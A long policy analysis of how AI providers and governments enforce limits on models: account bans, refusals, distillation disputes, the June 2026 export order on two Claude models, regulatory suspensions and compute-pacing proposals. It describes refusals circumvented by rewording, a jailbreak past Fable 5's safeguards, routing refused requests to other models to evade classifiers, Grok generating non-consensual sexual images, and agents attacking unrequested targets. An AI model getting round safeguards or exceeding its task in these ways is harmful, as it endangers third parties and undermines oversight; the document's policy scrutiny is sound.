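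A ban works best against someone who still needs the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic closed the account, the system was running on local computers with a local AI model, so it stayed in use after the ban.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a refusal that did not stop the user from going ahead. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, but few people had looked at them, so the campaign probably failed more because it lacked an audience than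 because ChatGPT refused to help.

Refusals are also inconsistent. Claude refused to write one "stability maintenance" report for a student at a Chinese police academy, but when the student reworded the request, it produced guidance naming ten citizens to target. It refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people, but wrote much of the software they needed to do it.

Some harm isn't visible in any single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app. The studio deceived users by telling them that these people were real, but it did so outside the conversations available to Claude's classifiers.

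These cases show what such companies can catch, but not how much they miss. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they aren't typical. Its larger sample of 832 accounts, banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, may also overrepresent clumsy attackers who reveal a lot, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to study. OpenAI couldn't verify how much money the scammers it banned had made, because its main evidence was what they had typed.

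### Logs and privacy

Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of their requests after answering them. This protects hospitals and law firms, but also people who are hiding something. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the application to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the researchers' requests, and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

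Anthropic cites such cases to argue that providers need to retain some data. But a provider that keeps logs can learn a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

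Courts and police can also obtain logs. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The order lasted until September and affected huge numbers of people with no part in the case, though it exempted customers with zero retention. That October, *Forbes* reported the first known US warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Every six months Anthropic publishes how many government requests for data it receives, but a foreign customer who wants to keep prompts from the US government has more protection if the provider never stores them.

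### The distillation dispute

The largest evasion campaigns Anthropic has reported were attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers, a method called distillation. Developers commonly and legally distill their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, especially its reasoning, the working a model writes out before it answers. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 accounts. Its September report accused seven companies and gave much higher numbers.

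| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

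The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic kept revising its count for Alibaba. In June it told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The later total covers a different period and may include accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet connected to Alibaba.

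Moonshot and DeepSeek are also accused of secretly sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, people who had chosen a Chinese model were unknowingly sending their data to an American company. Anthropic says this data included surveillance footage from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, and passwords for a Russian government database.

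The accused companies have published little that outsiders can compare with these claims. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement by the day after the February accusation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the state-run *Global Times* when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold China back. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's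 Question*.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this accusation, because the companies are its competitors and it wants Washington to tighten chip controls. Its complaint about theft is also weaker because it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. But besides a suspicious amount of traffic, its evidence includes internet addresses and account details that it matched to particular companies, and in some cases to named researchers. Other companies had seen the same activity. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which also found Chinese organisations training models on American output. The review makes the general accusation hard to dismiss, although it doesn't confirm Anthropic's totals.

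In July the White House made a more specific but weaker claim, alleging that Moonshot had improperly used Fable to create Kimi K3 (Semafor, *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. The dates support them, because Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on July 16. That might have been enough time for some late fine-tuning, but hardly enough to build the model. Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot mostly used the older Opus models.

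The main safety worry is that a copy has the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the copied answers concerned those subjects, and that the safeguards were not passed on. Similarly, CTGT found that DeepSeek's censorship didn't carry over to a model distilled from it. A developer can also use distillation to add restrictions. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

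Anthropic now hides most of Claude's raw reasoning behind summaries and uses classifiers to detect bulk copying. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because of the model's safeguards, but switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less well protected. One provider's defences can therefore push a copier towards the provider with the weakest defences.

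Washington threatened sanctions over distillation in July, but by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List for it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. That forecast concerns chips, so it doesn't show how much Moonshot would lose if it could no longer copy Claude's answers.

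## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone and trained a new safety classifier, and the government then let Anthropic restore access. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is probably the clearest case so far of a government using its power over API access to change what a model refuses to do.

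| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary review of new models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic takes them offline |
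| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials didn't object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By Anthropic's account, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had also helped test the model's safeguards.

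Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way round them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

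The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad, or to any foreigner in the United States without permanent residency, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

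Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *The Washington Post*, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI firm had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

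Those worries would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 at all. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's filters gave them little new.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration's case came mostly from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. He wrote on X that a trusted partner had shown how to get past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's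 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

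On June 30, Anthropic gave a fuller and slightly less reassuring account, adding that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But it reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when it lost its best product. Most of Anthropic's outside support also came from people with a stake in the outcome. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, but people in their field want access to such tools to defend computers. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who examined the jailbreak at Anthropic's request, found it easy to perform but thought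 the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk, according to Fortune (2026).

The two accounts conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Nobody seems to deny that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until the letter arrived, or that the bypass worked. The two sides disagree over whether the bypass could have led to anything worse. Sacks implied that it gave access to Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that it worked only for requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless.

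Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but it is less useful for judging what a more persistent attacker could have got with the same method. Neither side published the researchers' report.

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the technical case for an emergency order was weak. But the quotation comes from Anthropic's post announcing a settlement that both sides wanted.

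### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment period. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

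Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation against diverting goods or technology to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he feared such a diversion but applied the requirement to every country and every foreign national, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

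The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic employs an Indian engineer in San Francisco who can open the file containing a model's weights, the engineer has access to the technology itself, so it is easy to see this as a deemed export. But a customer in Delhi who asks the same model to correct some code gets only the corrected code.

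BIS had long held that merely using software over a network, like renting computing power, was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change that. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release if it doesn't reveal the technology.

Commerce's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers to a Chinese developer comes close to handing over the technology if the developer can use them to copy the model's abilities, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the rules explicitly leave object code out of deemed exports. The comparison is a strong answer to Commerce for foreigners living in the United States,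 but a weaker one for users abroad, because sending controlled object code out of the country can still be an export. However, an API customer doesn't receive the object code.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which the export is the individual answer. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of those items are tools for attacking computers. Under this theory, only answers containing that kind of information, such as working attack code, could count as exports when sent to a foreigner. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular outputs.

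Legal experts disagreed about the order as a whole. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

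The Bureau of Industry and Security was more careful in its November rule on remote use of AI chips, which applied the licence requirement to the chips' export. That rule also ended the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so stopping a model in future would probably require another letter or a new rule.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the notation used earlier, the company changed the filters *F* and reported no change to the weights *w*.

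The 99% figure is less reassuring because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred blocked requests from one account would be conspicuous. The figure also covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how often a new one would be blocked.

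The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the original bypass gave access only to ordinary defensive work, the change made Fable 5 less useful and hardly any safer, but the extra refusals were worth it if Sacks is right that the bypass was a real vulnerability.

Anthropic also agreed to give selected government agencies expanded early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. The company will tell the government about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this extends nearly two years of earlier work between them. The government issued the June order even though its testers had seen Fable 5 before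 launch.

The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, the company could comply with a similar order in future by blocking only foreign nationals. American customers would keep their access, which might make such an order easier for a government to impose.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic also had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in June it proposed four criteria:

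- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

The June proposal didn't include a formula for combining the scores, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. If each score runs from 0 to 3, Amazon's technique might, on Anthropic's account, get 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, and 3 for each of the other two, since it was simple and newspapers soon described it. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks fairly serious, while multiplying them gives 0.

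Multiplying seems closer to right, because a jailbreak that gives people nothing new isn't dangerous, however easy it is to use. The proposal draws on the standard scale for software flaws, which also gives a zero to a flaw with no impact. But multiplying puts great weight on capability gain, where the two sides disagreed most. An official who believed Sacks would have scored capability gain 3, for a product of 27 out of a possible 81.

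The score for a given jailbreak should also fall over time, as weaker and open-weight models become able to do the same things. A government using the scale would have to keep testing those models as well.

### Why the threat failed and the shutdown worked

The compliance condition helps explain why Anthropic held out at first. The company could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to comply in time was to withdraw the models. That made the cost of complying, *C*, roughly equal to the loss from having the government force them offline, *L*, so even a completely credible threat gave Anthropic little reason to agree.

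The shutdown changed the company's incentives. To get its best product back, it had to add a classifier, annoy some customers and cooperate more closely with officials, which was far less damaging than staying offline indefinitely. The same demand with a one-week deadline might have produced the same classifier without an outage.

The government never published a standard. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). The members asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the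 consultation and public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies.

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, and talks stalled on June 16. Officials eventually accepted much less than they had demanded.

Measurement was the strongest part of the case because both sides could test whether the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique. That test was nearly as definite as SWIFT's list of banks. The danger of such a clear test is that a developer can pass it by fixing only the example being tested.

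The order was out of proportion to the problem, at least on the public evidence. Lutnick stopped all foreign use of two models because of a weakness in how one of them handled security questions. He could have ordered Anthropic to suspend only requests about computer security, which its classifiers already tried to identify. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to repair their own software.

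Anthropic had a rough idea of how to get its models back, because Sacks had said publicly that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once the company had patched the jailbreak. But the process was informal, and the models returned in stages, with Fable 5 coming after Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 on June 26. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

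In the final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are also secret. This gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with the administration in general, but not necessarily to make its models safer.

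Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's objection was therefore to how the government used this power, and it called for a transparent process set out in law.

### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

The government already had a gentler plan, set out in the executive order of June 2. That order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. Under this framework, developers can give the government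 up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

OpenAI took a more cooperative route. On June 26 it released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limited release after seeing the models' capabilities. The company agreed to this as a short-term step but said it shouldn't become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computers. OpenAI scheduled the full release for July 9, according to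 Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight, so the request must have been harder to refuse. It was also much less demanding than the order to Anthropic, since delaying a launch by 13 days disappoints customers but doesn't break products they have already built. OpenAI used the time for more testing and did not report adding any safeguards at the government's insistence. The episode is therefore evidence that the government could delay a release, but not that it changed how the model behaved.

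In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. After that, voluntary review differed from compulsory review mainly in lacking the published rules a compulsory system would have had.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, which reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies. The exemption is odd for a policy about dangerous abilities, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as a licensing system in all but name. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered,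 or whether a participating developer could also share its model with other governments.

No second order like the one to Anthropic had become public by early December 2026, but one could exist, since BIS sends these letters privately. The first became public quickly because Anthropic announced it and had to explain to its users why two models had gone offline.

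## Using leverage to enforce safety standards

The Commerce Department obtained a new classifier from Anthropic by keeping two models offline that the company badly wanted to sell. Many advocates of binding safety rules think such rules need similar leverage behind them. A developer that holds a model back for more testing bears the whole loss from the delay, while its rivals gain customers and the public gets most of the benefit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. Those incentives remain when a developer promises to be careful, because it can break the promise. A rule can remove them if somebody can take away something the developer needs when it breaks the rule and give it back when it complies.

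Regulators and payment companies have already tried this on online services, including several that offer AI.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It saw no legal basis for collecting so much data to train ChatGPT. It also objected that OpenAI told people too little about this collection and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On April 11 the Garante gave the company a list of conditions, most to be met by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28.

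The suspension lasted four weeks, but it ended only 17 days after OpenAI received the Garante's list of demands. OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italians to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. It said it couldn't yet correct false statements that ChatGPT made about people, so the Garante accepted deletion on request instead.

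OpenAI kept the explanation and the form after the suspension ended. But these changes hardly affected which questions ChatGPT would answer, and a child could get past the age question by lying. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the original violations, and OpenAI appealed. A fine 20 months later puts much less pressure on a company than suddenly losing a country's users.

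Everyone in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, whatever they used it for. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to bypass it.

The Garante got much less from DeepSeek in January 2025. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, so the Garante ordered a block. A developer that earns almost nothing in a country has little reason to negotiate an end to a block there.

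### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

Several governments and regulators tried to get X and xAI to stop Grok from making sexualized images of people without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed. On January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and lets courts order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop working with a site. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26.

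X first responded on January 9 by letting only paying subscribers request images in public replies, which the British government called insulting to victims. On January 14, four days after the first national block, X announced that nobody could use the Grok account to put real people into bikinis or similar clothing.

Grok's public image output fell, but its private chatbot changed much less. Reuters reporters gave it photographs of themselves and colleagues, and often told it that the person didn't consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by then, and Indonesia did so on February 1, each after receiving assurances from the company. The three governments quickly got a reduction in public images, but gave up their leverage before anyone had shown that the model itself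 would refuse.

The blocks also cut off every harmless use of Grok in three countries, though anyone with a VPN could get round them.

### Card networks and the platforms that depend on them

Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China, and few online businesses can do without them. In December 2020 a *New York Times* column described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub. Four days later the site restricted uploads to verified users. Visa and Mastercard still cut off payments on December 10, and on December 14 Pornhub removed everything from unverified uploaders, which was most of its roughly 13 million videos. The change lasted, partly because Mastercard has since 2021 required banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites check the age and consent of everyone shown and review videos before publication. Performers who had done nothing wrong also lost income when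 the payments stopped.

The pressure on video game shops in July 2025 was much vaguer. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, asked payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Within a week Steam, the largest shop for PC games, banned anything that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks and banks, and removed hundreds of titles. A smaller shop, Itch.io, hid about 20,000 adult works from its search pages, including many that nobody had complained about, and later restored some of them. Developers whose games disappeared had nobody to appeal to. Mastercard said it hadn't required any of these restrictions. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that payment processors had passed on the pressure, citing a Mastercard rule about damage to its brand.

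A shop has good reason to remove too many works. Suppose doubtful works bring in 5% of its revenue and card payments bring in 90%. Removing all the doubtful works makes financial sense if keeping them creates more than a 1 in 18 chance of losing card payments, even if most of them are lawful and harmless.

Card companies have used the same pressure on AI. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor left that month anyway. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, where users had reposted them. The card networks were also selective. In January 2026, *The Verge* pointed out that they hadn't acted against X, a far bigger customer, over Grok's images.

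### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission similar power over general-purpose models across the EU. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself, through an API or with access to its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can invite the developer to offer binding commitments. It can also require the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores such a demand up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

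Developers' duties under these provisions began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered any model off the market.

The duties suit this kind of leverage fairly well because officials can check whether developers have met them. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. But deciding whether a risk is now low enough takes judgement, and a withdrawal order would hurt European businesses as well as the developer. For open-weight models, an order could stop only official distribution. Developers can also withhold a model from the EU before any order is made. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama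 4 models, for instance, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

### Making compute conditional on safety

Unlike these gatekeepers, suppliers of compute might be able to stop a developer from training a dangerous model. The US government could make chip licences conditional on outside safety tests for the models trained on the chips, or forbid cloud companies to rent a large cluster to a developer that hadn't passed such tests.

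This year's most detailed proposals concern "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the improvement of leading models so that safety work can keep up. In a September essay, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that Washington then seek an agreement with Beijing.

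In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five principles. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government or licensed testers could block internal training or a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety and security hadn't kept pace. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

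Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of that wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost worthless. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six more generations of models would add only 84 days of delay. The real gain would be smaller, because Anthropic's older models could still be used for research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the legislation but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry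 police itself, and points out that Anthropic wants to slow a race it is winning. These criticisms strengthen the case for a rule that binds everyone, because a company that slows down alone can lose its place to a less careful rival, and one that writes the rules can protect its lead.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further. It suggests starting with a temporary halt, then making companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. Publication removes most of the reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research, since competitors would get the results too. An alternative to these minimums is to allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

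In the project's preferred final stage, the government would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow about 1% a month. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, their combined risk would be 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). In a rough example, the project thinks the United States could achieve a similar risk, 40%, while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. But slowing down takes more time, and over 30 months the same limit would allow a 60% risk. The monthly limit would therefore have to fall as the slowdown lengthened.

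### How a compute limit would work

If the United States and China agreed that no developer could spend more than 20% of its compute on making models more capable, they would first have to define which work counts toward that share. A ceiling on the operations in one training run is easier to define, but it ignores improvements made through many smaller experiments. Another option is to limit results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. As Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit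 and still make a model much better at writing code or attacking computers.

To measure how companies use their compute, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log the chip-hours of every job, who ran it, and the code, data or model involved. The company would convert its different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had counted as harmless. In their example, pacing reduces the share of compute a company uses for capabilities from 66% to 20%.

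Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company allowed 20% could be using 26%. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, which leave only 5% for capabilities, it could be using 11%, more than double its allowance. Severe limits therefore need much more accurate measurement than moderate ones.

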